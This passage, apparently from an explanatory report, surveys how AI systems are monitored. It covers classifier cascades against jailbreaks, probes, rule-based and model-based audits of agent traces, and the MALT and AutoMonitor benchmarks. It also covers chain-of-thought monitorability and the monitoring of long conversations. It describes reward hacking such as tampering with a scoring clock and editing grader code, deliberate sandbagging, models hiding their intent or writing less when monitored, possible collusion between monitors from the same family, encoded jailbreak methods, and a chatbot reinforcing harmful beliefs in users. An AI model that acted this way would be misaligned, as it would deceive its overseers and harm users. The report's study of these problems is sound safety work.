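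These attacks also give the attacker worse answers, because a model reasons less well when it has to decode and encode. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions correctly, but only 32.3% under one such attack and 49% under another. The size of the drop varied a lot, so the team expects attackers to find versions that reduce performance less.

Anthropic addressed this with an exchange classifier, which scores the reply together with the input that led to it. The flavourings become suspicious once the classifier also has the message that defined them as code words. Questions split into scattered pieces are also easier to catch, because the model often reassembles them in its reply. The team used its input classifier on the whole exchange and needed no new training methods.

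The new classifier needed about 50% more compute than the old pair because a larger model now had to process the output. To reduce this, the team built a cascade, in which a lightweight classifier screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. The first stage can raise many false alarms because a flag there triggers a second check rather than a refusal. The final version replaced the first stage with one that needs even less compute.

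That first stage is a linear probe, a very small classifier that reads the guarded model's internal activations, the numbers a neural network computes while it processes text. The probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds them up to get a score. Since the model has to compute the activations anyway, the probe adds very little work. For a mid-sized open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 377,000 operations per token for a probe and 8 billion for a small separate language model. In tests on recorded jailbreaks, their probe nearly matched a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, although it flagged more harmless scientific requests. The two also tended to make different mistakes, so averaging their scores worked better than using either alone. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) similarly found that a probe which passed uncertain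 cases to a language model came close to the best language-model monitor with a fraction of the computation. It also found that a high-stakes prompt can get a lower score when it appears in a low-stakes context. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes attempts to improve on simple linear probes, for example by averaging scores over time. An outside company that uses a model only through its developer's servers cannot build a probe, because it has no access to the activations.

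In the final system, the probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which combined the probe's score with a Haiku-based classifier's score. The 2026 paper compares this system with the earlier designs. In that comparison, a "high-risk vulnerability" is an attack that gets substantial answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

| System | Computing cost (separate classifiers = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack queries | Refusals on production traffic |
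|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The final system uses about a fortieth as much compute as the single exchange classifier. Anthropic estimates that its compute overhead would be roughly 1% if it were applied to Claude Opus 4.0 traffic.

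The final system reduced refusals by less than the 87% Anthropic reports. That figure compares the new rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, which came from a different set of classifiers, categories and conversations. The 2026 paper gives a rate of 0.073% for its own version of the older design, and the drop from that rate is about a third. The final system also refuses slightly more than the two intermediate ones.

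The evidence suggests that the exchange classifier is more robust than the separate classifiers, but it relies on few vulnerabilities. Attackers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the separate classifiers and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. If the two systems were equally vulnerable, a result at least this favourable to the exchange classifier would occur by chance about one time in four. Attackers found one high-risk vulnerability in the final system in about 198,000 attempts and 1,700 hours of work, and no universal jailbreak. The better reason to prefer the exchange classifier is that it has the information needed to recognise both attacks, which the separate classifiers lacked.

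### Misuse and disobedience

Both versions look for content that a user should not get. They don't check whether the model is following its instructions. When OpenAI's long-running model published its contest entry against instructions, the entry contained nothing dangerous. A classifier trained on categories of weapons information would have correctly given it a very low score.

Sharma and colleagues suggest that new categories could extend their method to a model's own misbehaviour, but they did not test this. Their attackers tried to get answers to preset questions from a chatbot, not an agent with tools. Information about making nerve gas is dangerous in any conversation, but to judge whether an agent may publish a file, the classifier would also need the user's instructions as input.

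### Rules over tool calls

For agents, a developer can write rules over the record of tool calls instead of training a classifier. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, 2026) uses two types of rule. A single-event rule checks the action the agent is about to take, such as whether a shell command matches a risky pattern. A sequence rule also requires an earlier event in the record, such as sensitive data entering the agent's context before the agent sends a message out.

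In their system, the rules only select which actions a language model should examine for harm before the agent carries them out. Another language model wrote the rules, starting from a rule that selected every action that could change something or send information out. After each round, it received examples of missed violations and false alarms and proposed a revision. The researchers accepted a revision only if it raised a score, defined as the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate and a penalty for cost.

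On 149 recorded runs of office tasks not used in the tuning, this system detected 72.8% of unsafe runs with a false-alarm rate of 5.9%. Examining every action detected 81.5%, but it had a false-alarm rate of 11.8% and used more than three times as many tokens. Both detection rates count a run as detected if the examining model refused to process the record, apparently because of harmful content in it. Without those refusals, the rates could be as low as 55.6% and 64.2%.

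The missed cases show the typical weakness of rules. Ten unsafe runs were detected only when the language model examined everything, and in five of them the rules had skipped the decisive action. One was a software upgrade and another a call to a Python library, neither of which was on the keyword list. Two were browser clicks, for which the record listed each button's number but not its label, so no rule could have distinguished "Delete" from "Cancel". The system had also detected 95% of unsafe runs in the data used to tune it, so part of that result came from fitting the system to those same failures.

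### Comparing a monitor with chance

A monitor that uses only rules can be extremely fast. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) tested one on agents that used simulated tools, such as a calendar and a weather service. The monitor withholds an agent's answer after the second failed tool call, or when the answer contains a number that no tool returned. It took a median of 7 microseconds per trajectory, compared with 3.6 seconds for the agent's own language model.

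With GPT-4o-mini, an older, small model, the share of tasks with a wrong answer fell from 55.8% to 32.8%. The monitor withheld the answer on 33.5% of the tasks, and withheld answers don't count as wrong. Withholding the same number of answers at random would have lowered the share to 55.8% × (1 − 0.335) = 37.1%. So about 19 points of the 23-point improvement came from answering less often, and only about 4 came from choosing the right answers to withhold.

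Any monitor can be compared with random flagging. A monitor that flags a given share of runs at random will flag that same share of the violations and of the acceptable runs, and its precision will equal the base rate, the share of violations among all runs. A monitor does better than chance only if it flags a larger share of violations than of acceptable runs, so a detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate. Anthropic's prototype refused 44% of ordinary traffic, and random refusals at that rate would also have stopped 44% of attacks. The later version did far better than chance, blocking over 95% of attacks while adding 0.38 percentage points of refusals. The approval rules that Kekatos and colleagues tested on AgentDojo fall in between.

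Gurram's monitor lost even its small advantage under stricter scoring. The first scoring method counted an answer as correct if it shared certain words with a reference text, but the reference texts often described the task without containing the answer. Gurram then built a stricter check that recomputes what the tools should have returned. On the 475 tasks where this was possible, the monitor had withheld 186 answers, and the unmonitored agent had got 100 of those tasks wrong. Choosing 186 tasks at random would have caught about 130 that it got wrong. The monitor withheld answers on 30% of the tasks the unmonitored agent got wrong and 60% of those it got right. Some of this may be noise, since the comparison used two separate runs of the agent and identical runs disagreed on about 15% of tasks, but the result gives no evidence that the monitor could pick out wrong answers. In the revised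 paper, Gurram withdrew an earlier claim that the monitor reduced errors on every model that called tools.

The rule about unsupported numbers also flagged list numbering and parts of dates. The rule about failed calls seemed useful partly because the agents in the test were never told which parameters the tools expected. Once Gurram provided that information, most failed calls disappeared, and the rule rarely fired. When Gurram secretly changed a correct city or date in a tool call to a wrong one, the rule fired no more often than usual, because a valid request for the wrong city runs without an error.

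### Alarms that depend on the clock

Many monitors add up evidence over time. Each suspicious event raises a running score, which then fades, and the monitor sounds an alarm while the score is above a threshold. The developer must choose whether the score fades with each action or with each second. The choice matters because agents act at irregular intervals. They may take one action per second or wait minutes for a test to finish or a person to approve a step.

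*Bistable by Construction* (Modgil, 2026) shows that an agent's pace can determine whether a monitor raises an alarm. One of the paper's monitors adds 0.15 to a score for every error, caps the score at 1 and sounds an alarm at 0.7. The score decays with a half-life of 150 seconds. If an agent acts every 1.5 seconds, five errors in a row trigger the alarm. Once the score has reached 1, it takes about 77 seconds without an error to fall below the threshold, or about 50 actions at that pace. If the agent acts once a minute, the score fades by about a quarter between actions, so even if every action fails, it levels off near 0.62 and the alarm never sounds.

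Modgil tested a more elaborate monitor of the same type on 20 recorded software-debugging runs, replaying them at different speeds without changing the agent's actions. With one second or less between actions, the alarm went off in all 20 runs and never stopped. At 60 seconds it went off in one run, and at 150 seconds in none. The alarm did not reliably pick out a few important moments at any speed.

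A monitor whose score faded by a fixed amount per action fired at exactly the same points at every speed. This made it predictable but not necessarily selective, since it typically fired 26 times in runs of 25 to 59 actions. Another fix was to fire only when the score first crossed the threshold, and to reset the alarm only after the score had dropped well below it. This version fired at most three times per run in every condition.

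It is unclear how often real agents fall into the constant-alarm range. Modgil measured a median of 1.53 seconds between actions, but only in five short runs of a small model. According to a correction to the paper, a commercial agent system with larger models acted more slowly, and its shorter sessions never produced enough evidence to keep the alarm on. Developers therefore have to measure their own agent's pace before choosing a threshold, and again after adding a slower model or a human approval step.

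Fixing the clock does not settle when a monitor should interrupt. On the one run that people had labelled, alarms based on changes in the score matched only two of the nine moments at which at least two annotators would have stepped in, and Modgil attributed both matches to chance. The annotators' judgments were also a weak standard. In Modgil's earlier work, three trained people who marked where they would interrupt an agent agreed only slightly more often than they would have by chance.

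## How do model-based monitors work, and how often are they right?

A model-based monitor is a language model that reads a trajectory and reasons about it before giving a verdict. It is most useful when the verdict depends on why an agent did something or where an instruction came from, which fixed rules capture poorly. Zhang and colleagues give an example from a simulated security team of several agents. An attacker sends a phishing email with instructions falsely attributed to a trusted system. The agents pass the instructions along until one is about to add the attacker to a list of approved senders. Such an edit can be legitimate, but the monitor traces this one back through the record to the email and blocks it.

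### What the monitor receives and returns

In that system, the monitor receives the description of the agent's task, the agent's most recent records, and the rules that selected the action for inspection. Every request includes the task description, so the monitor still has any restrictions in it late in a long run. The agent's commands, messages and reasoning appear in full, but the system cuts ordinary tool output, such as web pages and command logs, to save space. The monitor does not receive evidence in the part that was cut, even if it is decisive.

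The monitor also needs instructions on what to look for. Zhang's team started with a general question, whether the latest action had a harmful consequence. The model that wrote the rules then refined this question along with the rules. The monitor answers "benign", "suspicious" or "malicious" and cites the records that support its answer. One "malicious" verdict or three "suspicious" ones flag a run. In five of the unsafe runs that the system missed, the monitor had examined the relevant actions, but its verdicts were too mild or too few.

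METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, asks its monitors for a score from 0 to 10 and a reason. A developer could then trade misses against false alarms by moving the threshold for flagging a run, but METR found that its monitors rarely used the middle of the scale. If a monitor gives only zeros and tens, every threshold from 1 to 10 flags the same runs.

### Reading a very long run

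Some runs are too long for a monitor to process easily. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that METR's investigation involved about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long.

A monitor that reads the whole trajectory at once can compare any step with any other, provided the record fits into its input. But if it rereads everything after each action, the total number of tokens it processes grows with the square of the run's length. A run of 1,000 steps with 1,000 tokens each produces a record of a million tokens, and the monitor would process about 500 million in total. The monitor is itself a language model, so it may lose track of early instructions in a long text, as agents do.

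METR's monitor reads the transcript in pieces, with the first five messages repeated in each piece so that each one includes the task. Each piece still leaves out what happened between those messages and its own part of the transcript. If the user gave permission for an action halfway through, a later piece will show the action without the permission. A violation can also be split across two pieces. In the earlier example of the salary file, one piece might show the agent copying figures into its notes and another might show it emailing the notes to suppliers. More pieces also mean more chances of a false alarm. If one flagged piece is enough to flag the run, and each acceptable piece has an independent 1% chance of a false flag, an acceptable run of 50 pieces has about a 40% chance of being flagged.

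A developer can add a summary of the earlier pieces to each new one, but the summary has to include details whose importance only becomes clear later. In the salary example, "The agent updated its notes" accurately summarises one step but leaves out the only fact that matters. A model may also refuse to write the summary. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* describes a test in which Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model, attacked a real software project. The model that was supposed to summarise Mythos's reasoning apparently refused at one point because the content described deception and hacking. A person who saw the refusal would have had good reason to look closer, but the summary left out the plan.

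The third option is an investigative agent that can search the record and open the parts it needs. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system that layers activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally a human response. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the reviewer examines the model's reasoning and tool use, while the investigative agent can go through the full transcript and decide whether a person needs to intervene.

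An AI investigator can miss evidence it doesn't search for and misread what it finds. METR used AI agents to analyse the Hugging Face transcripts and warned that they were often unreliable. Hall and Thompson quote METR's warnings that GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reviewing, and that METR's methods would not have held up if the analysis agents had been deceptive.

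### AutoMonitor-Bench

To measure how often a monitor is right, researchers need records in which they already know whether misbehaviour occurred. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides 1,505 pairs of such records. Each pair contains two responses to the same task, only one of which includes misbehaviour, so a monitor can't do well just by flagging tasks that sound dangerous.

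The pairs cover three kinds of misbehaviour. Safety and permission violations include harmful answers and insecure code. In the sycophancy and bias cases, a model answers correctly without a hint but gives a wrong answer when the prompt hints at it. In specification gaming, a model exploits a loophole in how its work will be judged, for instance by making up citations. Two experts had to agree on each of these cases, because specification gaming is often hard to tell from incompetence.

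In a test of 22 models as monitors, most of them fairly cheap, miss rates ranged from under 10% to about 70%, and false-alarm rates varied about as widely. GPT-5-Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed relatively little but raised somewhat more false alarms. Grok-4-Fast rarely raised a false alarm, while two Llama 3.1 models flagged a great deal of acceptable behaviour.

Across all the models, lower miss rates tended to come with higher false-alarm rates, but the trade-off was moderate (correlation −0.54). Differences in false-alarm rates account for about 29% of the variation in miss rates (the square of the correlation), so the monitors differ in quality as well as in caution. Many had both a higher miss rate and a higher false-alarm rate than at least one other monitor.

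Safety and permission violations were the easiest to catch. When Yang and colleagues required the monitors to quote evidence for a flag, the monitors missed fewer of these violations but raised far more false alarms, perhaps because incriminating-looking text is easy to find and quote. The monitors missed much more sycophancy, and asking for evidence helped little. The team attributes this to the influence of a hint often spreading through the reasoning rather than appearing in one passage. It is less clear whether a monitor should reason at length before it answers. The version of Qwen3-4B that does so missed far less than the version that doesn't, but two comparable DeepSeek models had similar miss rates.

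The team also trained the non-reasoning Qwen3-4B to be a better monitor. After training on insecure code, its miss rate for insecure code fell from 59% to zero, with only 3% false alarms, but its miss rate for specification gaming in code rose to 86%. After training on all 153,581 examples, which covered several kinds of misbehaviour, the model missed 70% of cases of a kind of specification gaming it had not been trained on, up from 49% before any training.

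Training on sycophancy led to low miss rates in almost every category, but it also raised the false-alarm rates to between 64% and 93%. A monitor that flagged 93% of answers at random would also miss only 7% of the violations. These results show that training a monitor on known failures can make it worse at catching others.

Most records in this benchmark are between a few dozen and several thousand tokens long, so the results are better evidence of how well a model judges a single piece of work than of how well it follows an agent for days.

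### Auditing the logs of agents

METR's dataset, MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts), is closer to real agent work. It contains 10,919 runs of software and research tasks by 21 models. People reviewed 2,690 of the runs, and METR tested its monitors only on those. The tests covered reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to get a better score, and sandbagging, in which it deliberately underperforms.

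METR found 103 natural examples of reward hacking, in which an agent had tried to get around the rules of its task without anyone asking it to. It found no natural examples of serious sandbagging, so it told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sabotage its tasks in various ways, and then had another model remove the signs of this instruction from the reasoning. For example, "Since I'm supposed to sabotage this task" became "I want to sabotage this task".

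GPT-5 was the best monitor. It would score a run with reward hacking higher than an acceptable run about 96% of the time. For sandbagging, the figure was 91%. METR estimated that its staff could handle a false-alarm rate of about 5% during an evaluation. At that rate, the best monitors caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging.

Some of the misses involved obvious tampering. In one run, an agent told to make a program faster instead altered the clock used by the scoring script, so the program appeared to run a thousand times faster. The change was plainly visible in the code, with a comment beside it. The monitor, o4-mini, gave the run a score of 0 and wrote that the agent had made valid improvements without tampering with timers. A monitor's written reason can help a reviewer check its verdict, but it is not evidence that the monitor has read the record correctly.

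A year later, Hall and Thompson reran these tests with GPT-5, GPT-5 nano and three newer models: GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. At a 5% false alarm rate, the strongest monitors caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. In one case that every monitor caught, OpenAI's o3 found that it shared some code with the program grading it and edited that code so that every submission would pass.

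The comparison with METR's results suggests that newer models are better at spotting reward hacking but not much better at spotting sandbagging. This may be because transcripts don't contain enough evidence of sandbagging. METR thinks that some sandbagging may be impossible to detect in a single transcript, because it can look like the work of a weaker model. An investigator would have to compare the model's performance across many tasks.

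Hall and Thompson also tried two other Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, but both refused to review the logs. The researchers suspect a different prompt would have worked, but they kept METR's prompt so that the results stayed comparable. Developers who use a model as a monitor have to plan for refusals, which may be most common on the runs that matter most. Zhang's team, for example, treated every refusal as a flag.

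Catch rates on MALT may be too optimistic. METR found the reward hacking by looking for odd scores, searching for words such as "cheating" and "hack", and using automated classification. A hack that all these methods missed would be absent from the dataset or among the runs that METR presumed harmless. The sandbagging was also often obvious, because the prompts had asked for it. METR regards a good result on MALT as neither sufficient nor necessary for detecting real risks.

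### What a 5% false-alarm rate allows

Hall and Thompson conclude that the models they tested cannot feasibly catch nearly every case of bad behaviour, but are extremely useful for estimating how common it is. An example shows why these tasks differ. Suppose 100 of 10,000 runs contain sandbagging, and a monitor catches 80% of them with a false-alarm rate of 5%. It will flag 80 of the bad runs and 495 of the 9,900 acceptable ones, so its precision is 80/575, or about 14%, and it will still miss 20 bad runs.

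Evaluators can estimate how common sandbagging is without knowing which flags are correct. Let f be the share of runs that the monitor flags, d its detection rate, a its false-alarm rate, and p the true share of runs with sandbagging. Then f = pd + (1 − p)a, so p = (f − a)/(d − a). In the example, f is 5.75%, so p is 1%.

This works less well when bad behaviour is rare, because the estimate then depends on knowing the false-alarm rate very precisely. If the rate in the example were 5.5% instead of 5%, the same number of flags would imply that only about 0.3% of runs were bad. Few developers will know the rate that precisely. Zhang and colleagues' monitor flagged 24% of the safe runs in one set of tasks and 6% in another, though both sets were small and came from the same benchmark. Monitors can therefore give a good estimate of how often a behaviour occurs when it appears in a tenth of runs,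 but when it appears in a thousandth, people would have to check the flagged runs.

### Finding the step that went wrong

A reviewer who receives a flag on a long run still has to find out what happened. Wang and colleagues used *HINTBench*, the collection that includes the invented Miami hotel address, to test whether models could identify the steps at which a run went wrong. They scored the models by F1, which ranges from 0 to 100 and is high only if a model finds most of those steps and raises few false alarms.

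Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 80.3 for deciding whether a run was unsafe, 45.9 for finding the risky steps and assigning each to one of five broad categories, and 36.1 when it had to choose the exact type of error. No model reached 37 on this last task. Part of the drop comes from having to name the error as well as find it. However, the scoring was generous about position, since an answer counted if it was within three steps of the right one and the runs averaged only 24 steps.

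Finding the cause of a failure is difficult partly because a mistake may have no visible effect until much later. For example, an agent can send a message to the wrong person because it skipped a check at an earlier step. A monitor that flags only the message has detected the problem but not its cause.

### Combining a monitor with advice

A monitor can also try to correct the agent. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents*, argue that one model shouldn't both judge a run and advise the agent, because asking for advice can bias the model toward finding something wrong. Bad advice can ruin a run that was going well. In one of their examples, an advisor told an agent to write code in a file that didn't exist. The agent spent its first ten steps looking for the file and never fixed the bug, though it had fixed the same bug in a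 run without advice.

Advice can also come too late to help. In another run, an advisor checked on the agent every five steps. At step 10, the agent had the faulty code in front of it, but the advisor wrongly told it to keep looking. The advisor suggested a fix after step 15, but the agent had already decided to stop.

The LivePlan system uses fixed rules to check for signs such as an agent repeating the same action or submitting a fix without testing it. When a rule fires, the system usually asks a stronger language model for advice, but only about the next step. If the agent is about to skip an essential stage, the system also blocks the action.

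The team tested LivePlan on bugs from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming tasks. The table gives the share of bugs the agents fixed.

| Agent's model | No advice | Rules with standard advice | Advisor every five steps | LivePlan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.8% | 25.0% | 28.8% | 34.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.2% | 18.9% | 26.1% | 28.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 52.5% | 54.2% | 54.5% | 58.0% |

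Some of the gain comes from letting a weaker model consult a stronger one, so the fairest test of the monitor is against the advisor that used the same stronger model and gave advice every five steps. LivePlan beat it by 2 to 5 percentage points. All these results concern unproductive behaviour, for which rules are fairly easy to write. An agent may break a user's restriction while working very efficiently, and the experiment doesn't test whether advice would stop it.

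### Why visible reasoning helps

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor that can read this chain of thought may find the agent's purpose there. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that models often explicitly stated plans to cheat, with phrases such as "Let's hack". People would struggle to find the same plans by checking thousands of lines of code.

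How much a monitor gains from seeing the agent's reasoning depends on the behaviour. When METR hid the reasoning from its monitors, they caught about as much reward hacking but less sandbagging. Reward hacking usually leaves evidence in the record, such as an altered scoring script, whereas a deliberate mistake can look like an honest one. The reward-hacking result is less certain because METR had only a few such runs with visible reasoning. METR also tried rewriting the reasoning to be shorter, vaguer or in a mixture of languages, which made little difference. But those versions still contained the agent's intentions in some form, and a model may leave its intentions out altogether.

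Siegel and Turpin's *Beyond the Black Box* describes models whose reasoning left out what had influenced their answers. During training, the models were rewarded for choosing the answer that a hint in the prompt pointed to, such as "A Stanford professor believes the answer is A". They learned to follow the hint, but their reasoning argued for the answer on its merits and rarely mentioned the hint. Training the models to admit when a hint had influenced them largely fixed this. They still followed the hints, but a monitor could now detect it. The experiment covered one simple kind of shortcut, and it doesn't show that a model would be equally open about a plan it had reason to conceal.

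### Why it may not last

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI measures it during training and before release because it can change as a model learns.

Training a model against a monitor is the clearest way to damage the monitor. Suppose a developer lowers a model's reward whenever the monitor finds a plan to cheat in its reasoning. The model can avoid the penalty by not cheating, or by cheating without writing down the plan, in which case it still gets the reward for completing the task. When OpenAI tried this, most of the misbehaviour continued and the models hid their intent. OpenAI therefore recommended that developers avoid strong training pressure on models' written reasoning. The reasoning then stays useful to a monitor but is sometimes unfit to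 show to users, so OpenAI suggested giving them a summary from a separate model.

Models could also learn to evade monitors without anyone intending it. In IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*, Mantas Mazeika, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, says models may learn in training that evading the monitors is the most efficient way to get their reward. He adds that this concern was mainly theoretical until recently.

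GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, gives some reason for the concern. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) assesses monitorability under ordinary and adversarial conditions. One adversarial test measures how well the model can control its reasoning when told to write it in a particular way. For reasoning of around 1,000 tokens, Astra followed such instructions 60.9% of the time, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. Two earlier models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 Thinking, followed them 16.1% and 1.7% of the time. OpenAI regards this ability as undesirable because reasoning that a model can shape at will is weaker evidence of what it is doing.

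A model with this ability won't necessarily use it against a monitor. But when researchers told Astra that a monitor was reading its reasoning, it sometimes wrote much less. Some of its successful simulated attacks contained only tool calls and no reasoning. Astra became even harder to monitor when researchers told it to evade the monitor.

OpenAI stresses that these results don't mean Astra routinely deceives users. Financial Express reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra triggered about half as many of the more serious misalignment flags as GPT-5.6 Sol. That is encouraging but hard to interpret on its own. Monitors flag only what they detect, so the count can fall because a model behaves better or because it has become harder to monitor.

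Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, doesn't seem to have reversed the trend. According to its system card, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model is better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz expects such monitoring to have little value soon in the cases that matter most, but accepts that, for now, monitors that see both reasoning and actions can catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape. METR's results on reward hacking suggest that monitoring actions alone can be enough when the misbehaviour leaves a trace in them. OpenAI is looking into monitoring the model's activations, which would not depend on what the model writes.

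### Monitors from the same family

Developers often use their own models as monitors. Anthropic uses existing Claude models to monitor AI agents on its infrastructure and to help assess new Claude models. Models from one developer tend to share training data and methods, so they may make the same mistakes. If an agent deletes a folder on the false assumption that the system keeps a backup, a monitor that makes the same assumption will not flag the deletion. The two models may also have learned the same idea of what a user would tolerate. More seriously, a monitor might recognise misbehaviour and deliberately not report it.

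An average miss rate can hide this problem. Suppose a monitor misses 10% of violations in a test set that covers many different models. If a fifth of one agent's violations come from a mistake that the monitor shares, and the monitor misses all of those and 10% of the rest, its miss rate for that agent is 28%. Adding a second monitor from the same family may not help much. If two monitors each miss 20% of violations, 4% will get past both when their errors are independent, but 20% will when they always make the same errors.

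There is little direct evidence of how large the effect is. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol sided with the agents it was reviewing. This fits the theory, since those were OpenAI agents too, but it doesn't show that another company's model would have done better. The results on MALT are just as ambiguous. All the sandbagging runs came from a Claude model, and the monitors based on Claude performed rather poorly, but METR suspects that its prompt didn't suit them. Hall and Thompson list bias towards models from the same company as one of the main open questions about AI auditing and have only begun to study it.

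Anthropic has also tested whether it could catch its models sabotaging its research. A person working with an automated auditing agent identified three models that engaged in overt sabotage and didn't accuse either of two harmless ones. The test was small, and overt sabotage is the easiest kind to find.

A monitor from another company should share fewer mistakes with the agent, but probably still some, because developers train their models on much of the same public text. A different kind of monitor may add more, as the probe did when Anthropic paired it with a language-model classifier.

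## How is a long conversation with a person monitored?

A monitor can block an agent's attempt to email a salary file, but a conversation often contains no such action to block. Each message may be acceptable on its own, and any harm comes through the messages' effect on the person. That effect appears in the record only if the person writes about it.

The monitor has to judge both whether the model follows its specification and whether the person is at risk. Someone in despair may still need help even if the model responds well, and a model can respond badly to someone who seems happy. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes a user who has not slept for two nights and enthusiastically says they are invincible and can drive around the clock. OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT might miss the danger and reinforce the belief by exploring it with curiosity.

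The evidence may also be a slow change over many sessions. In October 2026, the parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died by suicide, sued OpenAI. According to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), they say he had used ChatGPT occasionally for almost three years, for things like homework and hiking routes, before he asked it about Stoic philosophy. They allege that over the next three months it steered him towards nihilism and reinforced troubling ideas about life and death. IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) reports that two other plaintiffs allege months of psychological manipulation by ChatGPT led to psychosis. These are allegations, but they show how hard the monitor's task can be, since a question about Stoic philosophy is not in itself a reason for an alarm.

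### A change that no single message shows

Suppose a classifier scores each exchange between 0 and 1 for signs that a user is becoming dependent on a chatbot, and raises an alarm at 0.7. The developer also keeps a running total for each user. Each week, the monitor takes the highest score x, adds it to the total and subtracts 0.2, which is a little more than an ordinary week would score. The total never drops below zero:

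Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − 0.2)

The monitor raises a second kind of alarm when S reaches 1. S is a cumulative sum, which engineers use to detect slow drift in factory processes.

| Week | Most worrying exchange | Score | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user asks for ideas for a weekend with friends | 0.05 | 0 |
| 2 | The user finds the chatbot easier to talk to than people | 0.3 | 0.1 |
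| 3 | The user skips a sister's birthday to keep chatting, and the chatbot is pleased to have the company | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 4 | The user feels that nobody else understands them, and the chatbot agrees | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 5 | The user no longer answers messages from friends | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 6 | The user chats until four in the morning most nights | 0.6 | 1.3 |

No exchange reaches 0.7, but the total passes 1 in week 6. A second user who has one lonely evening with a score of 0.6 reaches a total of 0.4, which falls to zero after three ordinary weeks. Lowering the threshold for single exchanges to 0.5 would catch the first user in week 4, but it would also flag the second user for that one evening.

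The running total has weaknesses too. It would rise for a novelist who spends six weeks writing dialogue for a lonely character. It also only adds up scores given to each exchange in isolation. If the first user asked in week 7 for a polite text declining all invitations until spring, that request would score close to zero, although it might be the most worrying of all. To detect this, a monitor needs the earlier conversations or a summary of them.

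### What OpenAI has measured

In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation gets longer. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions their intent, but many messages later give an answer that violates its safeguards. This fits the experiments in which models did worse over several turns. OpenAI also found that its classifiers sometimes rated a message as less serious than it was and failed to block the reply.

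Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how common such conversations were and how much less often an updated GPT-5 fell short of the desired behaviour than the August version.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Drop in replies that fell short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 65% |
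| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% | 65% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | about 80% |

About 1,500 of every million weekly ChatGPT users have conversations that include explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. All these estimates are uncertain, and OpenAI warns that with events this rare, small differences in measurement can change the numbers a lot. Experts who rated ChatGPT's replies agreed on whether a reply was desirable only 71–77% of the time, so there is no firm standard to measure against. The improvements are also in what the model wrote, and a better reply doesn't always mean a better outcome for the person.

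OpenAI also built a set of long conversations chosen because models were likely to fail in them, and estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable. By March 2026 it had added tests in which a simulated user reacts to the model's replies, so that a conversation can develop in different directions. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), 98.5% of the model's messages complied with policy in both the mental-health and emotional-reliance tests, and 97.7% did in the self-harm tests. GPT-5.1 Thinking had scored 75.3% on mental health, 85.7% on emotional reliance and 90.4% on self-harm.

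These percentages are per reply, so the risk over a whole conversation is higher. If each reply in the self-harm test independently had a 2.3% chance of a violation, about half of 30-reply conversations would contain at least one. The real figure is probably lower because violations tend to cluster in the same conversations. The simulated users were also adversarial, so ordinary conversations should have fewer violations.

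OpenAI replayed de-identified conversations with the new model and estimated that about 27 replies in a million would violate its self-harm policy in ordinary use, before any other safeguards were applied. That number is low partly because few conversations are about self-harm. If 500 messages in a million show signs of suicidal thinking, as in October 2025, and all 27 violations were replies to those messages, about one in 20 of those replies would violate the policy. This comparison is rough because the two figures come from different models and periods.

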